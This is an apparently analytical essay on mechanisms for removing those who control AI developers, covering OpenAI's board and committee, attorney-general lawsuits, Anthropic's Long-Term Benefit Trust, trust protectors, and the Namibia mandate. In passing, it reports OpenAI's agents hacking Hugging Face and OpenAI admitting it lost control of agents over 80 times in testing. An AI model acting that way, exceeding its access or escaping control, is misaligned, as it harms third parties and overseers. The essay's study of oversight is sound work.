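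The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require safety measures or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, but it cannot remove anyone. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can observe all its meetings.

### The first year under the conditions

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in a private lawsuit that it had twice formally asked to delay a model's release, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that the company had not resisted. But *Not For Private Gain* points out that the reasons for these delays are not public. It also found no evidence that the Foundation employs anyone specifically to oversee the company, so the committee's part-time members may depend on the company's staff to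 learn about problems.

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its own board but not the company's. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of OpenAI's first year under the agreement, calls this appointment, made about six weeks before the deadline, the bare minimum. Still, the Foundation has a second independent director because two attorneys general insisted on one.

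If dismissing the company's leadership takes a simple majority of the full 11-member board, the two independent directors, Kolter and Christiano, would need four more votes from the other nine, who all sit on the company's board too. Two of those nine, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in 2026 and run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain.

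States began to investigate OpenAI more actively in 2026, though often for reasons unrelated to its charitable mission. In June, a group of 42 attorneys general was investigating its treatment of users, their data and children, according to Stan's (2026) *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. After OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the company to protect whistleblowers and to stop certain tests of its models' hacking abilities until it could run them safely. Alabama, one of the 15, then sent a subpoena for the names of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Such a list could help an investigator find witnesses, but it could also frighten employees, who are often the first to notice that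 a trustee is failing.

Delaware also served a subpoena, as Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* on 2 November, about a year after Jennings approved the restructuring. Delaware's investigation may matter more than the others because her office could use what it learns to enforce the Foundation's duty to humanity. But a subpoena only obtains evidence, and several steps would remain before anyone was removed.

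### What California asked for

Bonta went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He alleges in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without proper oversight. He writes that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

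Bonta brings the case for "the People of the State of California" rather than for humanity. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. Neither law is about charities. Bonta could have based a case on the Foundation's duty to its beneficiaries, but instead named the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company.

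Bonta does not appear to want any directors removed. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists the remedies in the complaint as injunctions, the return of money, the surrender of profits, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The phrase "other equitable relief" gives a judge some room for further orders, but a judge would be unlikely to dismiss a charity's board without a specific request. The lack of such a request is somewhat surprising, because Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's internal culture, and an organisation's leaders usually have the most influence over its culture.

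The penalties may not matter much to OpenAI. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The Foundation's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion. The court might count violations differently, for example one for each customer OpenAI misled, which would produce a far larger sum. But any penalty on the Foundation would come out of money it holds for humanity. An injunction could be more useful, since a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models and could punish the company for disobeying.

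The case is at an early stage. On 23 November, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Bonta had defended the suit in his weekly newsletter, but it described no ruling or new demand. No attorney general is yet known to have asked a court to remove anyone from either of OpenAI's boards.

### The Hershey Trust

We cannot yet tell from OpenAI's record whom an attorney general would favour if humanity's interests conflicted with those of local voters. A dispute over the Hershey chocolate company gives a clearer answer. Its founder, Milton Hershey, left most of his fortune in trust for a school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. By 2002 the trust held about 31% of the company's shares and 77% of the votes. That July, news broke that the trustees planned to sell this stake to diversify, because much of the school's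 money depended on a single company.

Many residents feared that a buyer would close the local factories. Mike Fisher, the state's attorney general and the Republican candidate for governor, went to court to stop the sale. He argued that it would harm the community, and won a temporary injunction in September. The trustees then voted 10 to 7 to reject a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley, the chewing-gum company. Fisher lost the election, and ten of the 17 trustees left the board that November under pressure from his office.

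Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated the cost of his intervention in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008). They used an event study, which measures how a share price reacts to news after allowing for movements in the wider market. The method has three steps:

1. Use past prices to estimate how the company's shares normally move with the market.
2. Predict the return on the day of the news as α + β × (market return), where α is the share's usual return when the market is flat and β is its sensitivity to the market.
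3. Subtract this prediction from the actual return. The difference is the "abnormal return", which the researcher attributes to the news.

Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the possible sale, and Klick and Sitkoff found an abnormal return of more than 25%. When the trustees abandoned the sale, the price fell to $65.00, with an abnormal return of nearly −12%. Klick and Sitkoff concluded that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. They put the trust's share of this loss, about 31%, at roughly $850 million.

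This may not all have been a loss to the children. A share price reflects what investors will pay for a company, and the school already had more money than it could easily spend. An injunction that preserves jobs may also do some good that the share price doesn't reflect. Pennsylvania's Commonwealth Court, which upheld the injunction, reasoned that the general public is the ultimate beneficiary of a charitable trust, so Fisher could ask whether the sale would harm the public.

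But the public that mattered to Fisher was mostly Pennsylvanians, some of whom could vote for him. The trustees had a plausible plan for the children's money, and Fisher opposed it for the sake of people the trust was not set up to help. If the plan was sound, the pressure on the trustees to leave was close to wrongful removal. The case shows that a state official can legally pursue local interests in the name of a charity's beneficiaries. It does not prove that Fisher acted for votes, since an attorney general with no election to win might have made the same argument.

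### Eight billion beneficiaries and two electorates

An attorney general who represents humanity faces the same temptation on a larger scale. Roughly one in every 7,800 people alive lives in Delaware, and about one in 200 lives in California. Someone in Kenya who thinks OpenAI's directors have betrayed humanity can write to Jennings, but cannot vote against her or make her investigate.

California also has a lot of money at stake. Half of the $366 billion in venture capital that the state's AI industry attracted in 2026 was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, and the investment helped to turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed a commitment to stay in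 California among the things he had won from OpenAI, which is good for Californians but has no obvious benefit for anyone else. However, the state's financial interest in OpenAI did not stop Bonta from suing the company a year later.

Delaware depends on fees from companies that incorporate there, which gives it a reason to keep them happy. Its officials have drafted a law that would limit the liability of people who own companies run by AI agents. Frank Burns, a state legislator, sees this as a way to earn more from incorporations by offering a "liability shield", according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). The proposal comes from other parts of the state government, and Jennings holds a separately elected office, so this is only indirect evidence about her. But an attorney general who dismissed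 the board of one of Delaware's most valuable companies might encourage other companies to incorporate elsewhere.

Charity regulators also have few staff. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Cindy Lott and colleagues, 2016) counted about 355 full-time-equivalent staff overseeing charities across all the American states. They handle everything from fake cancer appeals to hospital mergers, and few of them are likely to be able to judge whether a model is safe. Jennings partly solved this in 2025 by hiring outside experts. That works better for a single transaction than for constant supervision, especially if the trustee controls most of the information.

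State officials also have little power abroad. A Delaware court can decide who the directors of a Delaware corporation are, wherever they live. But it cannot easily enforce an order about computers in another country, and it has no authority over a Chinese developer that promises to serve humanity.

Federal officials could obstruct state attorneys general. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A congressional committee later demanded documents about Delaware's proposal for AI-run companies. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency* suggests that the demand could signal interest in limiting state AI initiatives. Charity law would be harder to attack because it is much older than AI regulation and applies to every kind of non-profit. But OpenAI has a contract with the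 Pentagon, and a president who relied on its models might try to protect its leadership from a state court.

The best reply to these objections is that attorneys general are the only public officials who now have a recognised legal duty to represent all of humanity against an AI developer. The assemblies and councils that might do it with more legitimacy do not exist or have no authority over these companies, so it would make little sense to give up a working power in favour of them.

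The power also has two strengths. It would be hard to use to seize control of AI, because an attorney general must persuade a court to dismiss a director and would not personally take over the technology if the court agreed. And Delaware and California can each bring a case, so a trustee who wins over one attorney general could still be taken to court by the other.

The attorneys general hold the only available power, but it is limited. They got their best results in 2025, when OpenAI needed their approval and could avoid a long fight by making concessions. They have much less leverage over a trustee who wants nothing from them. To remove one, they would have to go to court, which could take years, and OpenAI's directors may reasonably doubt that either state would try. Their power as charity regulators also covers only developers that a charity controls. No charity controls Anthropic, so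 the power to dismiss its trustees has to come from the documents its founders and investors wrote.

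## Can a named protector, or the investors, hold the power?

Judith can dismiss Daniel without going to court if Ruth's will gives her that power. An AI developer could similarly name an outsider in its founding documents who can dismiss the people in control. It could also give the power to its investors, who already have a reason to watch the company closely. Anthropic has tried a mixture of the two.

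### Protectors in private trusts

Protectors became common in the 1980s, when rich families began to move money into trusts in places like the Cook Islands and the Cayman Islands. The trustee was usually a local company that the family hardly knew. Settlors wanted a lawyer or an old friend to watch this company and replace it if necessary. Families later began to name protectors in domestic trusts too.

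A protector can act much faster than an attorney general. If Ruth's will lets Judith dismiss Daniel "with or without cause", Judith can remove him by signing a document, and nobody has to prove that the cheap lease was a serious breach. But Daniel gets no hearing, so an honest trustee is easier to remove too.

It is less clear whose interests Judith must consider. English judges have long treated a power to appoint trustees as fiduciary, so the holder must use it for the beneficiaries. In *Re Skeats' Settlement* (1889), the holders of such a power appointed one of themselves. The judge would not allow it, because people cannot fairly decide that they are the best candidate. A settlor can try to avoid this duty by stating that the power is personal to the protector. In the United States, the model law in Maine's bill gives most people in Judith's position the same duties as a trustee, but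 it does not cover the power to appoint or remove trustees. Her duties would therefore depend on the will and on older cases.

A protector with no duty to the beneficiaries can end up as the real owner. Sergei Pugachev, a Russian banker, put a London house and other assets into five New Zealand trusts. He was a beneficiary and the first protector, and could dismiss the trustees with or without cause. In 2017, the High Court in London ruled that he could use these powers purely for his own benefit and had never really given the property away, so his creditors could take it. His case shows the danger of letting one body both dismiss an AI trustee and choose the next.

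Other protectors do too little. A trust held the compensation of Robert McLean, a Missouri man paralysed in a car crash. The trust later sued its protector, a lawyer, for doing nothing while the trustees allegedly wasted the money. An appeal court let the claim go ahead in 2009 because the protector might have had a duty to act, but the claim failed in 2013. A protector who does nothing therefore runs little risk unless the trust's terms clearly require him to monitor the trustees.

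Courts can cancel an appointment that a protector made for an improper purpose, and they can dismiss the protector. Jersey's Royal Court removed a protector in 2012. In a family trust, a judge therefore supervises the protector, but only if someone with standing complains.

### Why a purpose needs an enforcer

A trust for a purpose may have nobody who can enforce it. In 1945, Viscount Astor put nearly all the shares in *The Observer*, a British newspaper, into a trust for goals such as good relations between nations and the independence of newspapers. An English judge struck the trust down in 1952 because its goals were too vague and, since they were not charitable, nobody had the right to enforce them.

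Jersey and the Cayman Islands now allow such trusts by statute, but the settlor must provide for an enforcer, a person who can take the trustees to court. In the Cayman version, only the enforcer can sue, even if the trust also benefits particular people. An enforcer asks a judge to make the trustees do their job, while a protector may be able to dismiss them directly. One person can hold both powers.

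"The long-term benefit of humanity" is at least as vague as Lord Astor's goals. If a trust with that purpose is not a charity, whether anyone will hold the trustees to it depends largely on who is chosen as enforcer.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's business. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted something more because this legal form allows directors to weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them directly accountable to anyone other than stockholders.

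The Trust fills part of this gap by choosing directors. It holds a single Class T share, which pays no profits, never expires and elects a majority of the board, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Trust can also remove the directors it elects. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that it also has no authority over strategy or daily management. To remove Amodei, the Trust would have to persuade its directors to dismiss him, or replace them with people who would.

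The directors control the AI, and the Trust can replace most of them, so despite its name, the Trust is more like Judith than like Daniel.

The Trust has five seats. Its members, also called trustees, choose new members in consultation with Anthropic and have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, members had one-year terms. In October 2026, four of the seats were filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

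Short terms normally make it easy to remove someone, but here the other members decide who stays. Members who get on well may keep renewing each other's terms, while a member who criticises the rest may lose their seat within a year. The consultation also gives the company some influence over its supervisors, though it is hard to judge from outside how much.

The Trust has sometimes been slow. It planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce one until May 2024. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, complained in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* that two members had left without being replaced. One was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Few people seem to have both the expertise and the independence for the job.

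According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the law professor John Morley and others, the company can enforce the Trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Stein-Perlman first suspected that stockholders could use this power to undermine the Trust. Someone independent later told him that the arrangement was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the Trust broke its rules, though he had not verified this.

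Even if that is right, the choice of enforcers is lopsided. The company and its stockholders have a strong reason to sue if the Trust interferes too much with the business. But if the Trust lets the company take reckless risks, it fails everyone else, and they have no right to enforce the Trust.

### What it takes to overrule the Trust

Anthropic has also described a "failsafe", under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without its members' consent. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch". They write that the failsafe's full details are not public, which is true of the Trust Agreement. But Anthropic had to file its certificate of incorporation with the state of Delaware, and Stein-Perlman obtained a copy in 2024 and quotes the voting thresholds in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

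| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1: every group approves | More than 50% of the founders' voting stock, of Series A preferred stock and of other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting stock, 50% of Series A and 75% of other voting preferred stock |
| Route 2: all voting stock together, except Class T | 75% | 85% |

Preferred stock is the kind that start-ups usually sell to investors, and Series A is an early batch of it. Under either route, 75% of the board also had to approve any amendment to the certificate. Once the Trust had elected three of the five directors, 75% meant four directors, so at least two of those elected by the Trust would have had to agree.

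These terms make the kill switch weaker than its nickname suggests. Investors could not use the first route without the founders, and the founders could block the second on their own if they held more than 15% of the votes. Stein-Perlman could not work out from public information how the votes were divided, but he tentatively concluded that the thresholds were reasonable. He had been more suspicious in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, where he pointed out that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. The certificate only partly resolves this concern, because the unpublished Trust Agreement may contain an easier route.

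### How the stock-market listing changes the terms

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, replaces this arrangement. It creates five classes of common stock, so a threshold based on preferred stock presumably cannot survive unchanged. The public will buy Class A shares. Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose.

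The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees vote on certain matters through Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If this reading is right, outside investors no longer hold the kill switch that Fried and Reiter described in May 2026.

In one respect, this is an improvement. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their stock, so a fall in its price should worry them less than it worries an ordinary investor. They also own less of the company than their votes suggest. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. Their combined stake is therefore roughly

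(7 × 240 million) ÷ (846.8 million ÷ 0.05) ≈ 10%.

But the founders also run the company that the Trust supervises. Amodei has one of the seven votes on how to use the Class F share, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has another. If the Trust's directors tried to dismiss him, the people who could overrule the Trust would include Amodei, his sister and five close colleagues. By the usual standards of trust law, that is a serious conflict of interest. The employees might check the founders, but they might also side with Amodei. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive in 2023, employees with valuable stock joined the campaign to bring him back.

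The founders would lose their power when the Class F share disappears, which happens once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The employees' Class E shares disappear with it. The blogger expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that, so the Trust may become most powerful just as the people who could overrule it leave. After the shares disappear, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

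### Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter would see that as dangerous because they worry about boards that do too much. Their main example is an ice cream company.

When Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to share control with a self-perpetuating board. The directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission", while Unilever ran finance and operations. For about twenty years, the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021, the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. Customers boycotted the brand, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever's investors lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever responded by giving the Israeli company everything it needed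 to sell the ice cream forever, so the directors' decision led to the opposite of what they wanted.

Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and think OpenAI's board also caused it in 2023. They think a kill switch reduces the risk, though they do not claim that such bodies always fail. They admit that the switch also makes the body less able to pursue its mission.

The evidence is thin, because Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with a body of this kind, and the one at Ben & Jerry's worked tolerably for two decades before it failed. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Unilever clearly suffered losses and the directors clearly failed, but a kill switch might not have served the mission. Investors with that power would probably have fired the directors for trying to leave Israel, whether or not leaving was right.

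### Can investors judge the people meant to restrain them?

The trouble with giving investors the power is that the supervisors exist partly to protect everyone else from the investors' interest in profit. Suppose that releasing a model now would earn stockholders $50 billion, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion. The expected damage is

0.001 × $100 trillion = $100 billion.

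Humanity should want the release stopped, but stockholders who judge only by their own finances should want it to go ahead unless they would bear at least half of the damage themselves. They will therefore make the right decision only in some cases.

| What the AI trustee does | Effect on investors | Effect on humanity | Would investors dismiss it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruins the company without making AI safer | Bad | Bad | Yes, and rightly |
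| Blocks a profitable but dangerous release | Bad | Good | Yes, but wrongly |
| Allows a profitable but dangerous release | Good | Bad | No, though it should go |

If Fried and Reiter's account is right, Ben & Jerry's belongs in the first row. They give less attention to the third row, although it is probably the worst for humanity. A supermajority requirement makes wrongful removal in the second row less likely, but it also makes rightful removal in the first row harder and does nothing about the third.

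Investors could be allowed to ask for a trustee's removal, with someone independent making the decision. They have money, lawyers and a strong interest in noticing incompetence. Amazon and Google might have influence even without a vote, because Anthropic depends on their computers. According to the same blogger, the company has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's.

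### Who removes the protector?

The independent decision-maker could be a panel of protectors for humanity whose only role is to judge the AI trustee and dismiss it if necessary. This leads to the same regress as Locke's argument, because someone must be able to dismiss the protectors, someone else must be able to dismiss that person, and so on.

The chain of supervisors either never ends, ends with someone whom nobody can remove, or loops back on itself. None of these necessarily makes the arrangement fail. The people further up the chain can have less power than the people they supervise. If a court could dismiss a protector for taking bribes, but could not choose a new protector or give orders to the AI trustee, people would have much less reason to capture the court. A loop can also work if each body has only limited power over the next. The only loop to avoid is the short one in which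 the AI trustee can dismiss the protector who judges it.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks who outside an AI company checks its decisions, and what that person can do when they disagree. An independent checker is neither paid by the company nor answerable to it. The independence of a panel of protectors therefore depends on who can remove its members and who pays them.

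Anthropic's Trust does fairly well on money, since its members own no stake in the company, but less well on removal, because the founders and employees may be able to overrule it. A panel for humanity would also need staff and technical experts. If the AI trustee paid for them each year, it could cut the budget after an unwelcome investigation. A large initial endowment would avoid this, but someone would have to provide the money and give up any say over it.

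Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three stages. First, a company publishes who holds each power, which it can do alone and almost immediately. Next, a contract gives an outsider the authority to stop the company. Finally, a law makes the arrangement binding. A panel of protectors could start with a contract, but if the AI trustee could amend that contract on its own, it could abolish the panel at any time.

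### Four ways to limit the protectors

Fixed terms remove a bad protector without anyone having to dismiss them. A single non-renewable term is better than a renewable one, because the protector has no reason to please whoever decides on renewals. Judges on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve one term of up to twelve years for this reason. But if someone bribes a protector at a random point in a six-year term, the protector stays in office for another three years on average, which is a long time in AI. Protectors may also want to work for the AI trustee afterwards, so the rules would need to ban that.

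Several bodies could each choose some of the protectors. The two chambers of Germany's parliament each elect half of the constitutional court's judges by a two-thirds majority, which makes it hard for one party to fill the court. Scientific academies, courts and consumer groups might each choose members of an AI panel. The AI trustee would then have to influence several of these bodies to be sure of a majority. But someone has to decide which bodies get to choose, and each may treat its members as delegates who owe it loyalty.

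A lottery makes it harder to plan ahead. Suppose that a hundred qualified people are willing to serve, and the AI trustee secretly controls twenty of them. If it could influence appointments, it might get three of its people onto a panel of five. If a lottery chooses the panel, the probability that it gets at least three is

Σ (k = 3 to 5) C(20, k) × C(80, 5 − k) ÷ C(100, 5) ≈ 5%,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. With fifty of the hundred under its control, the probability rises to 50%, so the lottery is only as good as the list of candidates. It also gives no protection against bribes after the draw.

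Venice used a mix of lotteries and elections to choose its doge, or head of state, from 1268 until the republic fell in 1797. A lottery picked thirty members of the Great Council, and another cut them to nine. The nine chose forty people, a lottery cut the forty to twelve, and further rounds produced the 41 electors who chose the doge. These rounds made it hard for a family to know in advance whom to bribe, but everyone in the first lottery belonged to the same small ruling class. A panel drawn from the world's AI experts could have a similar problem, since many of them have worked for the same few companies.

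Protectors could also be required to publish their reasons. English trustees generally do not have to explain how they used their discretion, which may be sensible in a family trust, where explanations could start a quarrel over every payment. For AI, outsiders need to know why a panel dismissed a trustee, and also why it investigated a complaint and did nothing. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the panel was satisfied with the trustee or neglected its duty. Some evidence would have to stay secret because it could help people misuse the technology. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a company may keep the content of a decision record confidential for a stated reason and period, but may not conceal that the record exists.

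But reasons help only if a court or some other body can read them and dismiss the protector, so they work best alongside one of the other limits.

With all four limits in place, a panel of protectors would probably be more independent than Anthropic's Trust and faster than an attorney general. Its claim to speak for humanity would be weaker than its claim to judge competently, because five honest experts would be deciding for eight billion people who had no part in choosing them. An assembly elected by those people would not have that problem.

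## Could a world assembly hold the power?

Nobody has ever elected a world assembly. The closest equivalent is the United Nations General Assembly, where each of 193 member states has one vote, and it has tried to dismiss a trustee. South Africa governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under a duty to serve the people who lived there. In 1966 the General Assembly voted to take the territory away from South Africa, but South Africa stayed for another 23 years.

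### The "sacred trust of civilisation"

After the First World War, the victors argued about whether to annex Germany's colonies. They settled on mandates, under which a state governed a former colony on behalf of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, called the well-being of the inhabitants "a sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa received the mandate for South West Africa and had to send the League a report every year.

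The International Court of Justice's *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971) gives the fullest legal account of what followed. The court, the UN's main judicial body, had held in 1950 that the mandate existed in the interest of the inhabitants and of humanity in general. The mandate is therefore about as close as international law has come to a trust for all of humanity.

The inhabitants had almost no say. The Covenant described them as "not yet able to stand by themselves", and they did not choose South Africa to govern them. They could petition the League, but only through the government they were complaining about. President Woodrow Wilson's draft of the Covenant would have let them ask the League to replace that government, but the final text omitted that right. An AI trustee could make a similar case for ignoring its beneficiaries, on the grounds that most people know too little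 about the technology to judge how anyone manages it.

### The failed case of 1966

The League dissolved in 1946. South Africa refused to accept the UN as its new supervisor, stopped sending reports and extended apartheid to the territory. In November 1960, Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, sued South Africa for breaking the terms of the mandate.

Almost six years later, the court rejected the case without deciding whether South Africa had broken them. The judges split seven to seven, and the president, Sir Percy Spender, broke the tie with his casting vote. The International Court of Justice's *South-West Africa Cases (Second Phase)* (1966) divides the duties in a mandate into two kinds. South Africa owed some duties to individual members of the League, such as respecting certain rights of their citizens in the territory. It owed its duties in carrying out the mandate,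 such as looking after the inhabitants and sending annual reports, only to the League as a body. Ethiopia and Liberia had complained only about the second kind, so they had no standing.

The two states argued that someone had to be able to enforce the trust. The court replied that international law did not let any member of a community sue in the public interest. It accepted that nobody might now be able to hold South Africa to its duties, but said that creating a right to prevent this was a job for legislators.

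The International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of lawyers, noted that the judgment drew criticism throughout the world. There was one practical argument for it. If every member of the League could have sued, South Africa might have faced 40 or 50 governments with different views of its duties. Charity law limits who can sue for much the same reason, but it still allows an attorney general to bring the case, and there was no such official here.

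### The vote to end the mandate

On 27 October 1966, about three months after the judgment, the UN General Assembly passed *Question of South West Africa* (1966) by 114 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. The votes against came from South Africa and Portugal, which had African colonies of its own.

The Assembly declared that South Africa had failed in its duties and terminated the mandate. In trust terms, this was closer to replacing the trustee than to ending the trust, because the duty to the inhabitants continued and the UN made itself responsible for the territory. The following year the Assembly set up a council of states to govern the territory, but South Africa never let the council in.

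Nothing in the Covenant allowed the League or anyone else to revoke a mandate. In its 1971 opinion, the court found that the power existed anyway. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. A mandate is partly a treaty.
2. Under general international law, a party can end a treaty if the other side repudiates it or violates a provision essential to its purpose.
3. A treaty does not have to mention this right, because the right comes from outside the treaty. Silence therefore does not exclude it.
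4. The League supervised the mandate, and the UN took over as supervisor, so the General Assembly could use the right.
5. South Africa did not have to agree. The League normally decided matters unanimously, but nobody can expect a wrongdoer to consent to its own dismissal.

South Africa objected that the Assembly had never properly investigated the facts. The court answered that South Africa had plainly refused to report or accept supervision, and that both were essential parts of the mandate. The same rule would be useful for an AI trustee, which may control most of the evidence about its own conduct. If refusing an inspection is itself a serious breach, the trustee cannot escape dismissal by hiding the records.

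The court also cited a 1918 pamphlet by Jan Smuts, who became South Africa's prime minister a year later. The pamphlet proposed letting the League take a mandate away from a state that flagrantly abused it. Smuts was writing about different territories, but the court thought the principle was the same.

The argument is weak at its fourth step. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, the British judge, dissented partly because he did not think the UN had inherited the League's supervisory role. The reasoning also depends on the mandate being a treaty, so it would not obviously apply to a private company that had promised to serve humanity. Anyone who wants an assembly to be able to dismiss an AI trustee should therefore put that power in writing.

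### What made South Africa leave

The General Assembly could not force South Africa out, so it asked the Security Council, the UN's smaller and more powerful body, for help. In January 1970, the Council adopted resolution 276, which declared South Africa's presence illegal and called on other states to avoid dealings that implied otherwise. The International Court of Justice then concluded, by 13 votes to 2, that South Africa had to withdraw immediately. But the court pointed out that calling a situation illegal "does not by itself put an end to it", and South Africa rejected the opinion and stayed.

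By then South Africa was at war with SWAPO, the Namibian independence movement, which had begun an armed campaign in August 1966, two months before the vote. The conflict merged with the civil war in neighbouring Angola after 1975, and Cuba sent tens of thousands of troops to support the Angolan government. The Security Council imposed an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977, but Western vetoes blocked broader sanctions. The US Congress imposed trade sanctions in 1986. By 1988, the war had become expensive and neither side was close to winning. American diplomats then mediated an agreement under which South Africa would leave Namibia and Cuba would leave Angola. The UN supervised an election in November 1989, and Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990.

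The war, sanctions and diplomacy explain the timing of South Africa's departure much better than a vote held more than two decades earlier. But the vote did take away South Africa's legal claim to the territory, and other states refused to recognise the local governments that South Africa set up there. The vote also gave the UN a recognised role, which probably helped ensure that South Africa's departure led to a supervised election rather than a friendly government of South Africa's choice.

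An AI trustee that stayed for 23 years after its dismissal would be a much bigger problem than South Africa was, because South Africa became weaker and more isolated during that time, whereas an AI trustee might become more powerful with every new model.

### Replacing the head of the Seabed Authority

The General Assembly had to improvise a power of removal, whereas the International Seabed Authority has had a written procedure for choosing its leader from the start. The UN's 1982 convention on the law of the sea vests the minerals of the deep seabed in "mankind as a whole", and the Authority manages them on mankind's behalf. All of its roughly 170 members sit in its Assembly, which elects a secretary-general to run the organisation for four years.

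Michael Lodge sought a third term in the job in 2024. Mongabay's *Brazil's Carvalho to lead ISA following predecessor's controversial term* (2024) reported that critics accused him of siding with mining companies when he should have been neutral. New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2024), reported that he was nominated by Kiribati, which was working with The Metals Company on plans to mine the seabed. Shortly before the vote, The Star's *Nasty fight over seabed agency leadership* (2024) described allegations of payments to help secure votes and of a possible job offer to persuade a candidate to withdraw. No court has ruled on any of this.

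On 2 August, the Assembly elected his opponent, the Brazilian oceanographer Leticia Carvalho, by 79 votes to 34. She had promised to make the Authority more transparent. The result shows that an assembly of states can replace a leader whom many of them distrust, even when money may be helping his campaign.

But Carvalho won with the votes of fewer than half the members. More than 30 states could not vote because they owed the Authority money, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024), which reports on UN environmental meetings, counted only 113 valid ballots. RNZ also reported that the chief executive of The Metals Company joined the queue to hug her afterwards. The hug is not evidence of capture, but a company that loses a sympathetic official can try to win over the next one.

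The election also came at the end of Lodge's term. The convention has no procedure for dismissing a secretary-general mid-term, so members who distrusted him in his first year would have had to wait for the next election.

Dismissing the Authority itself would be harder still. States would have to amend the convention, which requires approval from the Authority's own Council and Assembly and then ratification by three-quarters of the states that have joined. If the Authority failed, its member states would also be judging themselves, since they sit in its governing Assembly. The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under American law. An AI trustee based in a state that had not joined a treaty could ignore the treaty's assembly in the same way.

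### How few people could dismiss a trustee

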